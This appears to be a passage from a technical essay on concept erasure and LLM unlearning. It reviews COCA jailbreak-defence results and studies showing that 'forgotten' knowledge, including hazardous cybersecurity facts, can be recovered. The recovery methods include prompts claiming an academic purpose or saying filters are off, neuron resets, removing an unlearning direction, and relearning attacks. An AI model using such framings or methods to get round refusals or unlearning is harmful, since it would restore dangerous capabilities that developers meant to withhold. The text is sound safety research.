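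The failure on jailbreaks is real even though the proof does not explain it. Yang and colleagues' remedy, concept concentration (COCA), changes the training data. GPT-4o rewrote the responses to 10,000 harmful requests so that each contains reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved and a check for unsafe ones before the refusal. The researchers mixed these with 60,000 harmless examples and trained LoFiT and ReFT on the mixture. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

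| Model and method | Jailbreaks, ordinary data | Jailbreaks, COCA | Plain requests, ordinary data | Plain requests, COCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9 | 10.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3 | 22.4 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0 | 16.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5 | 20.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

This did not reduce the LLaMA model's performance on maths and coding tests, where its average with LoFiT rose from 43.6% to 44.3%. The Qwen model also refused fewer safe prompts, with the rate falling from 32.8% to 21.2%. But jailbreaks disguised as code still succeeded 36% of the time on LLaMA with LoFiT, the better of the two methods.

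Two alternatives blocked about as many jailbreaks but had other drawbacks. Affine concept editing, which applies a fixed affine map to the vectors without training, let 9.3% of jailbreaks through on LLaMA, but the model's maths and coding average fell to 7.3%. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to scramble its vectors for harmful requests, let 7.8% through and kept the average at 44.1%. But the rerouted model's responses to harmful prompts were often broken, and all 200 requests written in cipher produced malformed text.

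Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that COCA concentrates all the information about harmfulness in one direction, but the proof covers only the covariance between the vectors and the concept. For a two-valued concept, that covariance always lies along a single direction, whatever nonlinear information the vectors contain.

COCA also probably does not erase anything. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and COCA trains the model to write down what makes the request harmful. In the researchers' plots, harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart after training than before. The low success rates show that the model's behaviour improved, but the concept became easier to read from its vectors. MANCE, by contrast, was meant to make safety and sycophancy unreadable.

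### Forgetting facts

Machine unlearning, unlike concept erasure, aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The ceiling H(X|A) concerns how a representation varies with a concept that changes from one input to the next, such as gender. It therefore does not directly limit the removal of a single fact stored in the weights, such as an author's birthplace. Exact unlearning is also possible in principle, by training a new model without the data. Practical methods try to get the same result with less computation.

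Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared six such methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, which Microsoft Research publicised in its post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). They first trained a small Llama model on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of those authors. The two methods that change only the prompt failed the standard test once there were 10 or 20 authors to forget. Three of the four that change the model itself scored above 0.91 out of 1 for how closely the model resembled one never trained on facts about the forgotten authors.

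The researchers then attacked the four altered models with prompts that a second language model wrote and revised. Some prompts claimed an academic purpose or told the altered model that its filters were off. These attacks recovered the answers 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

The true rates may be lower. An attack counted as a success if an automated judge scored the response above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the correct answer. When a person checked ten responses, the judge was wrong about three, including two invented answers that it had counted as leaks. The study also gives no success rate for a model that never learned about the authors, although some answers are guessable. In the paper's main example, an attack reveals that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from the name. Other answers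 would be hard to guess, such as the Prix Goncourt that the same author supposedly won, so at least some of the information had survived.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick A, B, C or D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before that training.

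In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning brought back some of the suppressed answers. This evidence is somewhat ambiguous, because the reset also copies information from the original model. A different experiment mostly avoids this problem. For two of the methods, unlearning had shifted the model's internal vectors in one common direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. Removing that shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model.

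Both studies show that removal is incomplete in practice, but they don't prove a limit, since a better method might remove what these methods left behind. Nine of the 23 models did not meet the Anthropic researchers' criterion for retained knowledge, although missing one criterion doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

Successful recovery can be misleading too. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an attack which directly optimises the model's input vectors can make it produce any information, so the attack's success does not show that the model had retained anything. There is a similar doubt about the learned words that revived erased concepts in image generators. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes two principles for better tests, one of which is that they should add as little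 information to the model as possible.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearned models had forgotten facts or only suppressed them. They retrained the models on some of the facts that the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that no one could infer from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught the models those facts, so the models must have kept them. There is still no standard test that reliably separates suppression from real forgetting, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

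### Working the answer out again

Even if a method completely removes a fact, the model may be able to infer it from other facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with real encyclopedic knowledge and found that related facts, even those in which the model had low confidence, can make unlearning much less effective.

The earlier limit does apply here. Suppose a doctor is equally likely to work at any of eight hospitals, two in each of four cities. Identifying the hospital takes 3 bits. If erasure removes the hospital from a model but keeps the city, anyone who knows where the hospitals are can still recover 2 of those bits. The city plays the same role as the task label Y, where a representation that keeps everything about Y must leak at least I(A;Y) bits about A. The model can leak less only if erasure also removes some information about the city.

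The way models store facts may make this problem worse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In one Llama model, the same neuron contributes the name "John" whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of John's Gospel. Switching that neuron off to suppress the first answer could therefore weaken the second, which is unrelated.

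A user can also put the missing knowledge back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that language models can learn from their prompts, so a model can use knowledge it no longer stores if the prompt supplies it. They conclude that even exact unlearning cannot stop a model from helping with a forbidden task, and that developers will still need to filter content. This objection matters less for privacy, because someone who must type in a patient's diagnosis before the model can repeat it learns nothing from the model.

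### Leaving the data out

Developers can instead filter the unwanted facts out of the training data, so the model never learns them. Filtering produces the result that unlearning is meant to imitate, and it leaves no suppressed copy of the facts in the weights for an attacker to restore. A filtered model would also show how many answers a model can guess without having learned the facts, a baseline missing from Gupta and colleagues' attacks.

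The main difficulty is deciding what to leave out of the training data. A filter that removes only explicit instructions for an attack may leave enough related material for the model to infer them. A stricter filter would also remove text that people need for defence, since a description of a software flaw helps people both exploit it and fix it. Developers must choose before an expensive training run, and they would have to train again to meet a later request for removal.

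Filtering training data works better for specific facts than for broad concepts. Removing only the most obvious expressions of gender would not be enough, just as it is not enough for word embeddings, so a developer who wanted a model with no representation of gender would have to remove most ordinary writing about people. Shumailov and colleagues' objection also applies to filtered models, since a user can put the missing facts in the prompt.
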